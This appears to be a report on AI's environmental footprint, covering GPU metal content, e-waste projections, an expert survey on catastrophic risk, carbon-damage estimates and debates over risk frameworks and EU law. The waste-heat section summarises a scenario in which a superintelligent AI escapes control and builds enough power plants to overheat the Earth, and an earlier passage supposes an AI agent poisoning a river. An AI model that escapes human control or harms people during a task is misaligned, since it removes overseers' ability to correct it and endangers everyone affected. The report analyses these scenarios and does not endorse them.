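The card contains more copper than any other element, about 1,374 grams, nearly all of it in the heat sink that cools the chip. The next largest amounts are of iron (46 grams), tin (20), silicon (13) and nickel (11). The card contains only half a gram of silver and 0.04 grams of gold.

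Falk and colleagues then estimated how many cards it takes to train a model. OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train GPT-4, so they used an outside estimate of 1.73 × 10²⁵ operations. An A100 card can perform about 9.8 × 10²¹ operations in a year at full speed, or about a third of that in practice. Training GPT-4 would therefore use up about 5,000 cards if each lasted one year, or 1,676 if each lasted three.

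Falk and colleagues found that the 5,000 cards contain about seven tonnes of toxic elements. Nearly 99% of that weight is copper, which they classify as toxic because mining and processing it can harm health. Without copper, the total is about 94 kilograms, mostly nickel and chromium, with small amounts of lead, arsenic and other metals that can do harm at much lower doses. The seven-tonne figure is therefore a poor measure of how poisonous the hardware is, though it is a reasonable estimate of the metal that goes into it.

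### Weighing metals by scarcity

Life-cycle assessments often combine metals into one score, the abiotic depletion potential. Each metal has a factor, usually its yearly extraction rate divided by the square of the reserve left in the ground, relative to the same quantity for antimony. Multiplying each metal's weight by its factor and adding the results gives a total in kilograms of antimony equivalent (kg Sb eq).

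Mistral gives a factor of 2.35 for gold and 0.000000161 for copper, so the 0.04 grams of gold in an A100 count about 450 times as much as its 1.4 kilograms of copper. The score therefore measures scarcity rather than damage around the mine, and a copper mine could poison a river with little effect on the score.

*More than Carbon* (Falk et al., 2025) covers the A100's life cycle from mining to disposal. Morand and colleagues report that most of the card's life-cycle damage in that study, especially its greenhouse gas emissions, comes from using it. Metal depletion, however, occurs mostly in production, where the heat sink and circuit board account for nearly all of it.

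ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, extends this work to eight graphics cards. Excluding use, emissions range from 60 to 150 kilograms of CO₂e per card. For the A100, ADEME's values are 126 kilograms of CO₂e and 0.00605 kg Sb eq. Taking the card apart instead of relying on standard data changed the carbon estimate by less than 2%, but changed some results for minerals and metals by up to 33%. Estimates of metal depletion for cards that nobody has dismantled are therefore less reliable than estimates of their emissions.

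Mistral's results show that this measure is still uncertain. The company reported 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent for a page-length answer and 660 kilograms for training Mistral Large 2 and running it for 18 months. At ADEME's value, making about 109,000 A100s would have the same impact as those 660 kilograms, which seems far too many GPUs for one model from a young company. Servers and other equipment would explain part of the difference, and Mistral may have used other factors or data. Mistral said it had to approximate the impact of making GPUs because no reliable inventory existed.

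### Whose mine is it?

Falk and colleagues cite evidence of dangerous levels of toxic metals near mines in sub-Saharan Africa. However, they did not trace the metals in the A100 to those mines, which would be hard to do because smelters mix ore from many sources and the same copper can end up in a graphics card, a phone or a house. A typical life-cycle assessment gives each product an average share of the damage per kilogram of metal, which doesn't show whether a mine opened or expanded because of demand from AI.

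AI's measured footprint also depends on whether assessors count the devices people use to reach AI services. getAbstract's *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* summarises an assessment of the image generator Stable Diffusion in which users' devices and networks accounted for over 85% of metal depletion. Most people would own a phone or laptop anyway, but an assessor who attributes part of that device to AI will get a much larger footprint than Mistral, which left users' devices out.

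Industry totals also depend on sales figures that Nvidia does not publish, so Falk and colleagues did not estimate a total. Morand and colleagues used sales estimates that the research group Epoch AI derived from companies' financial data. They estimated that producing the Nvidia AI cards sold in the year to September 2024 emitted about 700,000 tonnes of CO₂e and caused metal depletion of 18.7 tonnes Sb eq. The depletion total is essentially about three million cards multiplied by the same six grams for each, so it gives only a sense of scale.

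### Discarded servers

The main projection of AI's electronic waste comes from Wang, Tzachor and colleagues in *Nature Computational Science*. They estimated how much computing generative AI would need under several rates of growth, how many servers that would require, and when companies would throw those servers away. GovTech's *How much e-waste is GenAI expected to create by 2030?* reports that annual waste would rise from 2,600 tonnes in 2023 to between 0.4 and 2.5 million tonnes in 2030. The total for 2020–2030 would be 1.2 to 5.0 million tonnes.

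The researchers called these "initial gross estimates" and did not intend them as a precise forecast. Physics World describes the five-million-tonne total as a worst case. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) cites a projection that the world will produce 82 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2030, of which AI servers would make up between 0.5% and 3%. In 2022, documented collection and recycling covered only 22.3% of the world's electronic waste.

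The upper end of 2.5 million tonnes looks too high for 2030. The IEA cites a memory limit of about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, which equals about 190,000 racks of 130 kilowatts each. If a rack weighs 1.5 tonnes (an assumption for illustration), a year's output weighs about 290,000 tonnes, most of which would become waste in 2030 if servers last three years. Networking equipment, storage and faster replacement could raise the figure, but would have to raise it more than eightfold to reach the upper end.

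Wang and colleagues assumed a three-year server lifetime based on historical data, according to WordDisk's *A rising tide of e-waste, made worse by AI, threatens our health*. Falk and colleagues assumed one to three years for GPUs under heavy use. They cite a study of 18,688 Nvidia GPUs that needed replacement or other intervention after about 2.8 years on average, but also anecdotal reports of cards lasting five to seven years. A single lifetime for the whole server is a simplification, since operators often replace accelerators, drives and memory separately.

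Wang and colleagues found that keeping servers for one more year would avoid 62% of the projected waste, and reusing their modules would avoid 42%. Extending server life from three years to four would reduce waste by only 25% in a fleet of constant size, but the reduction is larger in the projection because the fleet is growing rapidly. Suppose a company buys 100 servers in 2025, 250 in 2026 and 625 in 2027. With a three-year life, it discards all 975 by the end of 2030. With a four-year life, it discards only 350 by then, a 64% reduction, but the other 625 become waste in 2031. Much of the projected saving is probably a similar delay, and the reduction becomes permanent only if companies buy fewer replacements.

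Keeping older chips in use also takes more energy. If performance per watt keeps improving by 30–40% a year, a new chip can do about three to four times as much work as a four-year-old one with the same electricity. An operator who keeps the old chip running at full load reduces waste and mining but uses more electricity for each answer. Moving the chip to lighter work, or to a site with spare clean electricity, would reduce the impact of that extra electricity use.

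## Could AI's environmental harm reach a catastrophic scale?

AI's environmental harm can pass a threshold for catastrophe set in dollars, but it falls well short of thresholds set in deaths or collapsed ecosystems. At a widely used carbon price, running AI-focused data centres from 2026 to 2030 would cause roughly $120 billion of climate damage, spread over the whole world and several centuries. In a 2025 survey that set its threshold at $100 billion or a million deaths, experts put the chance of catastrophic environmental harm from AI by 2030 at 12%, even with sensible precautions. The harm would become much larger only if AI led the rest of the economy to burn more fossil fuel, or if AI's own energy use grew far beyond current forecasts.

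### The survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran the survey as a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons before revising their own. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed two years' relevant experience or three substantial publications on AI risk.

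The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, out of the 24 subdomains in the AI Risk Repository. For environmental harm, they saw the repository's short definition, so their estimates should mostly be about AI's environmental footprint, not harm from an AI agent's actions, such as poisoning a river.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

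| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | None, or minor and reversible |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to significant, at least partly reversible |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Long-term or ecosystem-level |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Widespread ecosystem collapse, extinction of species |
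| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Devastation of a continent, or global ecological collapse |

MIT FutureTech, which led the study, says experts were told to use the highest level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible. An expert could therefore rate environmental harm as catastrophic because of its cost alone, without expecting any ecosystem to collapse.

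The experts considered two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Even with these mitigations, the experts still gave five risks a chance of catastrophe above 10%. They put environmental harm, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks at 12% each, and inequality and the concentration of power at 11% each.

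PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press article, gives a business-as-usual figure of 17% for environmental harm. This figure is less certain than the 12% because the article wrongly names fraud as the experts' most common top concern, which was actually weapons and cyberattacks.

If the 17% figure is right, the experts thought environmental harm was unusually hard to reduce. Competitive dynamics, a race among developers that leads them to release unsafe systems, started from almost the same figure (16.6%) but fell to 7% with mitigations. One expert thought environmental harm would persist because large models and data centres would continue to use energy and strain resources.

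However, environmental harm was not among the five most severe risks under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues ranked severity by average harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and the top five risks averaged between 3.44 and 3.49. A risk with a fairly high chance of the worst outcome can still have a lower average if experts expect its other outcomes to be mild.

All the experts, including those who had not rated environmental harm, also chose the three risks that worried them most. The five risks chosen most often were each picked by between 21.6% and 26.8% of the experts. Environmental harm was not among these five, so at most 21.6% chose it.

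### How much weight the 12% can bear

Only 34 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, the smallest group for any of the 24 risks. With 34 answers, the average would fall from 12% to 10% if one expert lowered their probability of a "catastrophic" outcome by 68 percentage points. The average also doesn't show whether the experts agreed. It would be the same if four were certain of catastrophe and the other 30 ruled it out.

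Saeri and colleagues used 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and warned that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below it. They described pragmatic mitigations only briefly to avoid steering the experts' answers, and acknowledged that the experts may have imagined different policies. For environmental harm, these could range from more efficient chips to a ban on new gas-fired power stations for data centres.

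The experts may also have disagreed about how much harm to attribute to AI. Vasco Grilo, a reader of the post announcing the results (Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*), asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. Some of the experts' comments suggest that attribution is a real problem. One rated the insurance industry extremely vulnerable because changing patterns of natural disasters make its models inaccurate, which is an effect of climate change as a whole. Another said environmental risk is already severe without AI and that AI adds a significant portion.

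However, the experts cannot all have counted climate change as a whole. Rebecca Newman and Ilan Noy estimated in 2023 that climate change already causes about $143 billion a year in damage through extreme weather. An expert who counted all of that damage should have put the chance of catastrophe close to 100%. The 12% could be an average of estimates from experts who counted very different things.

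The panel's makeup is another reason for caution. Its members were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than such forecasters do. People who agree to take part in a survey of AI risks may also be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 people the team invited, directly or through other participants, 163 completed the survey. The panel was 79% European or North American, so it had few members from many of the countries where mining and electronic waste do the most harm.

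Some of the study's limitations could make the estimate too low. The scale does not directly include harm to animals, although its environmental column mentions species extinction. Five years is also a short time for damage that builds up slowly.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Saeri and colleagues cite American dam safety guidelines as an example. A dam failure kills identifiable people downstream in a single event, so the comparison suits a cyberattack on a power grid better than it does emissions spread across the atmosphere.

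### The damage in dollars and deaths

A rough calculation can test whether the footprint could reach the study's threshold. It uses the social cost of carbon, an estimate of all the harm that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does worldwide, including to health, crops and property. Economists add up this harm over centuries and discount it, giving less weight to harm further in the future.

1. The IEA projections described earlier imply that AI-focused data centres used up to 155 TWh in 2025 and will use about 465 TWh in 2030. If their use grows at a steady rate, they will need about 1,570 TWh in total from 2026 to 2030.
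2. At 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, this electricity causes about 630 million tonnes of emissions. The 400 grams is a round figure between the 345 grams for Google's local grids and a world average of roughly 450.
3. The US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate of the social cost of carbon, published in 2023, is $190 a tonne for emissions in 2020. At that price, the damage comes to about $120 billion.

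The result is just over the $100 billion threshold, but it changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the calculation | Damage |
|---|---|
| No change | $120 billion |
| $51 a tonne, the US government's interim value from 2021 | $32 billion |
| $340 a tonne, the upper of the agency's three 2023 values | $210 billion |
| $1,000 a tonne, close to an estimate by the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig | $630 billion |
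| All data centres, not just AI-focused ones | $280 billion |
| 94 grams per kWh, Google's figure after clean-energy contracts | $28 billion |
| Only damage that occurs by the end of 2030 | $5 billion |

The last row matters most for the Delphi study, which asked about harm over the five years to 2030. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2028 does nearly all its damage after 2030. If the $190 of damage from each tonne were spread evenly over an indefinite future at the agency's 2% discount rate, it would come to $3.80 a year. AI's emissions would then have caused only about $5 billion of damage by the end of 2030. An expert could therefore reasonably answer "catastrophic" only by counting the damage that emissions before 2030 will do later.

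The calculation also depends on treating many small losses as one large loss. At $190 a tonne, any activity that emits about 105 million tonnes a year, less than 0.3% of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, does $100 billion of damage in five years. Aviation emits roughly nine times as much, so it reaches the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe about every seven months. One of the experts similarly objected that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing.

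The $100 billion financial threshold is also open to question. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. At $10 billion, every row of the table except the last would count as catastrophic. Raising the threshold also left a gap in the scale between $10 billion and $100 billion, so the $32 billion result does not fit any level.

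The rating is lower when harm is measured in deaths. In 2021 the economist R. Daniel Bressler estimated that, if future emissions are high, every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. At that rate, the 630 million tonnes would cause about 140,000 deaths, which would rate only as severe on the study's scale. Reaching a million deaths would take about seven times the emissions.

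The environmental column has the lowest rating of the three. AI's emissions over the five years would warm the planet by about 0.0003°C, based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate of the warming caused by each tonne. That much warming could not devastate a continent, although it could in principle help to tip an ecosystem that was already close to collapse.

The calculation leaves out several other costs. Making the hardware might add about an eighth to the emissions, or $15 billion to the cost, if Google's ratio for its newest chip holds across the industry. Water use and mining also do damage. Air pollution from power stations and backup generators harms people sooner than carbon dioxide does. Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the health costs of American data centres could exceed $20 billion a year by 2030. Their figure covers all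 data centres, and costs would be lower in the earlier years, so AI's share over five years would probably be below $100 billion.

### The case that the footprint is small

Some writers think public concern about AI's footprint is out of proportion. Andy Masley, an American blogger, argues that using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment and that people who want to cut their emissions should look at how they travel, heat their homes and eat.

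The figures for ordinary use support this. A typical Gemini prompt in 2025 caused about 0.09 grams of emissions, so someone who sent 100 prompts every day for a year would cause about 3.3 kilograms, as much as driving a typical American petrol car for 13 kilometres. The climate damage would come to about 60 cents.

The total is also small compared with other sources. On the assumptions above, AI-focused data centres caused about 0.16% of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions in 2025, and would cause about 0.5% in 2030 if world emissions stayed level. Such a small share can still cause $120 billion of damage because climate change as a whole is so costly.

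One reply is that averages for short prompts leave out the most demanding uses. A person who runs ten agent tasks a day at 120 Wh each would use about 440 kWh a year. At 345 grams per kWh, that would cause about 150 kilograms of emissions, about as much as driving 600 kilometres. This is only about 3% of an average person's carbon dioxide emissions worldwide, but it is 46 times the emissions of the person who sends 100 short prompts a day.

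Critics also point to AI's growth. Schön and colleagues cite research finding that the cost of training the leading models has risen about 2.4-fold each year since 2016. If the electricity use of AI-focused data centres continued to triple every five years after 2030, it would reach about 4,200 TWh in 2040, roughly what the United States uses today for all purposes. This is an extrapolation, and the IEA expected growth to slow after 2030 in its 2025 analysis. Still, AI's small share today is weak evidence about the risk from an industry that plans to grow several times over.

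Local effects are the strongest objection to relying on world averages. Data centres of all kinds used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, compared with about 1.5% worldwide. AI's tiny share of the world's water use doesn't help a town whose water system is strained. The Delphi panel considered companies that supply computing power and data barely vulnerable to most AI risks, with environmental harm among the few exceptions. One expert mentioned conflicts over where to build data centres and who gets the resources.

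Local harm can still be serious without approaching the study's highest level. A water shortage in one town, or polluted air around one site, would normally count as minor, substantial or severe. Masley's comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but not to a planning authority deciding whether to approve a particular data centre.

### Rebound, lock-in and cheaper oil

AI could do far more damage by changing the wider economy than by using electricity. Schön and colleagues studied this possibility for the German Informatics Society in a government-funded project on systemic and existential risks. They define systemic environmental risks as harms that come mainly from AI's integration into society and infrastructure, and that can spread and grow through feedback.

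Their framework has three levels:

- **Structural conditions** are the circumstances in which companies develop AI, such as concentrated power, weak regulation, commercial pressure and secrecy.
- **Amplification mechanisms** spread or increase the harm. They include rebound effects and path dependencies, in which early choices make later changes difficult.
- **Manifested impacts** are the results, such as depleted resources, pollution, the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge, and ecosystems and communities that recover less easily from shocks.

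Schön and colleagues built the framework from a literature review, for which the first author alone selected the sources. They also interviewed six people, two for each of the case studies on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste. They used these interviews to illustrate the framework, not as evidence of how common the problems are, and they acknowledge that the size of the risks is uncertain. The framework therefore helps to identify possible chains of harm, but the evidence for each link has to come from other sources.

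The first link in the rebound argument is well supported. AI has become much more efficient, yet total electricity use has kept rising. The energy used for Google's median text prompt, for example, fell 33-fold in a year. This does not prove that efficiency caused the growth, since companies have also launched new products and trained larger models. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to know how much people would have used AI if it had remained expensive.

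Adding a direct rebound to the $120 billion would also count some of the damage twice, because the IEA's projections of data centres' total electricity use already include any extra use that results from cheaper answers. The calculation omits rebound elsewhere in the economy, for example when a delivery company saves money with AI and spends it on more vans. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found few studies of such systemic effects. Just over half of these (53%) were favourable to AI, compared with 92% of studies of particular applications.

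Fossil-fuel lock-in is easier to trace because power stations last for decades. A one-gigawatt gas plant that runs at 60% of capacity emits about two million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 60 million over 30 years. If each tonne does $190 of damage, nine such plants would do more than $100 billion of damage over their lifetimes, most of it after 2030.

There is good evidence that data centre growth is keeping fossil plants open and encouraging companies to build new ones. In 2025, for instance, Georgia Power cited growing demand, much of it from data centres, in its plan to run coal units for longer. It is much less certain that these plants will operate for their full lives, because governments could tighten emissions rules or cheaper clean power could make them uncompetitive. Data centres also support low-carbon power. Microsoft, for example, agreed to buy electricity from a restarted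 reactor at Three Mile Island.

AI-assisted oil and gas extraction could have the largest effect of the three, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Burning oil and gas emits about 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If AI increased their use by 1%, it would add about 200 million tonnes a year, slightly more than the emissions from all AI-focused data centres in 2030. The extra damage would pass $100 billion in less than three years.

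For AI to have that effect, several things would have to happen in turn:

1. AI lowers the cost of finding and producing oil and gas. This has reasonable support, including the savings of 10–20% in the industry analysis described earlier.
2. Companies use the savings to produce more. In 2019 ExxonMobil and Microsoft expected digital tools to help add up to 50,000 barrels a day in the Permian Basin, an oilfield in Texas and New Mexico, by 2025. That was a forecast, and the tools included ordinary cloud computing.
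3. Prices fall, and people burn more fuel in total. If use rises by 0.3% for every 1% fall in price, a price cut of just over 3% would produce the 1% increase.

The last step is the least certain, because producers elsewhere might cut output to protect prices, and cheaper gas might replace coal, which emits more. A catastrophic effect is therefore plausible in theory, but nobody has shown that it is happening.

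### The emissions AI could save

AI could also cut more emissions than it causes. Cutting the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions by about a third of 1% between 2026 and 2030 would offset the 630 million tonnes from running AI-focused data centres over the same period.

Published estimates of AI's potential to cut emissions are much higher. The IEA calculated in 2025 that widespread use of existing AI applications could save about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, more than four times the emissions it expected from all data centres that year. These applications include finding methane leaks, running factories more efficiently and managing heating in buildings. Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated that AI could save 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in electricity, food and road transport. In a report for Google, Boston Consulting Group suggested that AI could cut world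 emissions by 5–10% by 2030.

None of these figures measures what AI has saved so far. The IEA warned that adoption was not on course to achieve the savings it estimated. Stern and colleagues assume that AI speeds up the spread of low-carbon products such as electric cars and meat substitutes, but that spread also depends on prices and government policy. The Boston Consulting Group figure rests largely on the firm's experience with its clients, which is a weak basis for a global estimate.

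The research is also skewed towards positive findings, because so many studies cover tools built to help the environment. Savings can have rebound effects. Software that shortens lorry routes cuts fuel use per delivery, but by making deliveries cheaper, it can increase demand for them.

The systems with the largest footprint are also often not the ones that save emissions. A program that forecasts wind power or adjusts a building's heating may need very little computing, while much of the planned expansion is for large language models, agents and video. A company could therefore keep most of the climate benefits without building every planned data centre. That would change if large models led to important advances, such as better batteries or cheaper nuclear power.

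Cutting carbon dioxide emissions anywhere in the world can offset AI's effect on the climate, but it does not reduce the harm to people who live near a polluting generator or an over-pumped aquifer.

### Environmental risk in Chin's list of catastrophes

A few writers include environmental harm among the catastrophic risks of AI. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), Ze Shen Chin examines six such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk.

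Chin compares the risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, how far it reaches, and whether it follows a simple chain of cause and effect. Chin then maps the steps from an initial hazard to the final harm so that developers and governments can look for places to intervene. Environmental damage usually accumulates as a side effect of decisions by many companies and customers, whereas an attack with a biological weapon is intentional and has an identifiable attacker.

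The list shows that this kind of analysis can include gradual catastrophes. It is weaker evidence that an environmental catastrophe is likely, because Chin chose risks that people commonly discuss, and describing a plausible path to harm does not establish how likely it is. The paper is also not wholly independent of the Delphi study, because Chin co-authored that study, and many of its co-authors also took part as experts.

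### Waste heat

The most extreme environmental scenario comes from writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe how such a system, pursuing its own goals, could build so many power plants and computers that their heat would make the Earth uninhabitable. This could happen even without carbon dioxide emissions, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat.

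People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres, the resulting waste heat comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps more than 2 watts per square metre, over 50 times as much, so waste heat has hardly any effect on the world's climate today.

A hundredfold increase in energy use, to 2,000 TW, would release about 3.9 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is close to the extra heat trapped by a doubling of carbon dioxide, which climate scientists expect to warm the planet by about 3°C in the long run. A further tenfold increase would bring far greater warming. Unlike warming from carbon dioxide, most of this warming would fade within decades if the machines stopped.

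At 2% growth a year, a hundredfold increase in energy use would take about 230 years. If energy use doubled every year, as it might if machines built more machines with little human labour, it would take less than seven years. Data centres are very far from this scale. They used an average of 0.055 TW in 2025, and their use would have to grow about 36,000-fold to reach 2,000 TW on their own.

Waste heat already has some local effects. PPC Land cites a 2026 study in which the land surface warmed by about 2°C on average after a data centre opened. Some of that warming could come from replacing vegetation with roofs and asphalt, so the 2°C figure does not isolate the heat from the servers.

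The amount of added heat also depends on the energy source. Nuclear fission, fusion and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so they add much less heat. But to produce 2,000 TW at 20% efficiency, they would have to cover roughly a third of the world's land, leaving far less room for farms, forests and wildlife.

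Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a consequence of losing control of AI, so its likelihood depends on whether such a system is possible and whether people could stop it. Today's electricity use provides almost no evidence on either point. People could also choose to expand energy use that far while remaining in control, but if growth were slow, they would have decades of rising temperatures in which to change course. If energy use doubled every year, they would have only a few years.

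## Does environmental harm belong in AI risk management?

The size of a harm does not determine which rules should cover it. AI's environmental footprint fits badly into a safety framework built around dangerous capabilities, because testing a model does not show how its owner will power it. The footprint fits better into a developer's decisions about how much computing capacity to build, where to put it and what electricity to use. Some legal scholars argue that EU law already treats the footprint as a systemic risk, but their argument under the AI Act has a weak step. In the dispute over xAI's gas turbines in Tennessee and Mississippi, prompt enforcement of air-pollution law would probably have done more than adding environmental harm to a list of AI risks.

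Including environmental harm caused by AI behaviour in risk management is less controversial. If an AI agent might poison a river, developers can test for the behaviour and add safeguards, as they do for other accidents and misuse.

### The case for leaving it out

Focusing on what models can do gives developers a practical procedure. For biological weapons, testers can measure how much a model helps a novice, engineers can train it to refuse such requests, and the company can withhold the model if the refusals fail. Electricity use involves no comparable capability to test or request to refuse, so listing it in a risk framework would never trigger a safeguard.

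However, developers also use these frameworks to set rules for protecting models from theft and to decide who approves a release, and neither depends only on testing the model. A developer can also forecast the electricity for a training run better than it can predict the trained model's capabilities, because it has to order chips and power in advance. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility for a risk by who can address it, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. They observe that an actor may be well able to address environmental harm but much less able to address misalignment. So a developer could control its environmental footprint with a power budget or a minimum standard for generators, even though the footprint does not suit a capability threshold.

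Another objection is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever its source, so a rule for AI alone would miss nearly all of the problem. Thousands of American economists signed a statement in 2019 that called a carbon tax the most cost-effective way to cut emissions. When all firms pay the same price for carbon, they make the cheapest cuts first, and no official has to decide whether a chatbot is a better use of electricity than a steelworks.

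A separate rule for AI could even be pointless where emissions are already capped. The EU limits total emissions from power stations and heavy industry and lets them trade allowances. If data centres there used less electricity, power stations would need fewer allowances, and other polluters could buy the spare ones. Total emissions would fall only if the authorities also cancelled some allowances.

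This argument depends on a carbon price or a cap. The United States has no national carbon price, and neither Tennessee nor Mississippi has its own. A price of $190 a tonne would add about 6.6 cents to each kilowatt-hour from a grid that emits 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. That is not far below what American factories typically pay for the electricity itself, so it would be a strong reason to choose cleaner power.

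The carbon price would do less to limit the amount of computing. It would add about $1.7 million to the cost of the hypothetical training run described earlier, with 100 racks of chips. If each rack costs $3 million and lasts four years, using the hardware for 100 days costs about $20 million. A developer in a hurry would probably pay the extra 8% or so.

The reasoning also applies only to gases that mix through the whole atmosphere. Nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, mostly harm people downwind, and water shortages are local too. For these local harms, the alternative to an AI framework is local permits, which protect people only if somebody enforces them.

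Anthropic defends a short list of risks by arguing that a company builds better safeguards when it concentrates on a few. According to Saeri and colleagues, the US standards institute's AI Risk Management Framework also notes that organisations must set priorities because resources are limited. If environmental harm qualifies because it is serious and widespread, so do job losses, discrimination and several other harms. A safety team that had to cover them all would have less time to check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A long list can also make a company look careful even if it does little about any of the risks on it.

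But a company can set priorities properly only after comparing the risks. Saeri and colleagues describe the ISO 31000 approach as ranking risks by their impact, weighted by likelihood, and dividing effort accordingly. A company that excludes its environmental footprint before estimating it has skipped this comparison. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue similarly that lawmakers may sensibly limit duties to the largest models, to spare small firms or focus enforcement, but that this choice doesn't show that other models are safe.

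Environmental and safety work also compete for resources less than it first appears, since the people who negotiate power contracts do not test models for biological risks, although senior managers have to attend to both. The need to set priorities is therefore a good reason to keep AI's environmental footprint out of a frontier safety framework, but a weak reason to leave it out of a company's risk management altogether.

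The last objection is that the harm is gradual and partly reversible. Meta and OpenAI both prioritise risks that are sudden or impossible to undo. Precautions before release matter most when the harm can't be corrected afterwards. Nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights once a developer has published them, whereas a government can tighten the rules the year after a data centre pollutes too much.

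Some kinds of environmental damage are easier to reverse than others. Nitrogen oxides clear from the air soon after a turbine stops, but a child who has developed asthma in the meantime may have it for life. An over-pumped aquifer can take decades to refill. Hacker and colleagues treat environmental damage as a prime example of irreversible harm, largely because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long.

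### The case for including it

Developers control much of the footprint. On a grid that emits 40 grams per kilowatt-hour, roughly France's level, electricity for the hypothetical training run would cause about 1,100 tonnes of emissions. On a coal-heavy grid at 600 grams, the same run would cause about 15,800 tonnes. The developer also chooses how large a model to train, how soon to start and whether to fit pollution controls to its generators. The claim that a developer's safety decisions have no bearing on the footprint is therefore wrong. Steelmakers make similar choices, however, so this does not make pollution a special AI risk.

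The people harmed are often not those who benefit. In the Delphi study, experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks overall, and developers and public authorities to be the most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues compare this with moral hazard, in which people take more risk because somebody else will bear the consequences. Schön and colleagues find that environmental burdens fall disproportionately on marginalised communities, while a few well-resourced companies and institutions benefit.

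That is a stronger case for outside rules than for adding AI's environmental footprint to a voluntary framework, because under a voluntary framework the company that benefits would write the policy, interpret it and decide when to change it. A permit hearing at least gives nearby residents a formal right to speak.

Gaps in environmental law are another reason to include environmental harm in AI risk management, but lawmakers can usually close a gap in air-pollution law by amending that law. An AI rule would have a clearer purpose where AI itself causes the problem. For instance, a developer racing its competitors may install a power station faster than regulators can review it, or a government may decline to enforce the law because it considers the data centre strategically important. Both problems appear in the xAI case.

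The growth of computing also contributes to both AI's environmental footprint and its dangerous capabilities, so slower growth could reduce both risks. But one risk can change without the other. Solar panels cut a data centre's emissions without making its models safer, and better algorithms can produce a more dangerous model from the same electricity. A developer could sensibly use one record of its chips and running times to assess both risks, but it would still need separate safeguards for each.

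The easiest argument to accept is that a framework should state what it omits, as the 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) does. A developer can do this in a few sentences. The statement matters most when a company claims that the benefits of its models outweigh their risks, because readers need to know whether the company counted pollution among those risks.

### Is the footprint a systemic risk in EU law?

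Hacker and colleagues argue that AI's environmental footprint already counts as a systemic risk under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. If they are right, companies covered by these laws must by law assess and reduce it.

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of "specific":

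- **The type of risk is new.** A risk would count only if less advanced models did not pose it at all. This would exclude even help with cyberattacks, which older models can also give.
- **The level of risk is higher.** A risk would count if it were significantly greater in the most advanced models.
- **The capability is present.** A risk would count if it came from anything the most advanced models can do, including ordinary text production, even if weaker models can do it too.

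They would prefer a more open rule, like the third reading, but conclude that the second fits the law best. The Act's recitals describe systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities, and guidelines from the EU's AI Office treat high-impact capabilities as more than routine text or image generation.

They then apply the second reading to the environment. They argue that the most advanced models, especially reasoning models, use disproportionate amounts of energy and water, so the environmental risk is greater in these models and meets the test.

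The argument is weakest where it moves from models to capabilities. Hacker and colleagues show that advanced models tend to use more resources, but the definition of systemic risk concerns risks specific to what those models can do. A huge, badly trained model would have a large footprint without any high-impact capability. Energy use can also fall as models improve, as it did for Google's median prompt. Hacker and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty with hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots produce. More advanced models tend to hallucinate less, so they see only "a narrow road" to counting hallucinations as a systemic risk.

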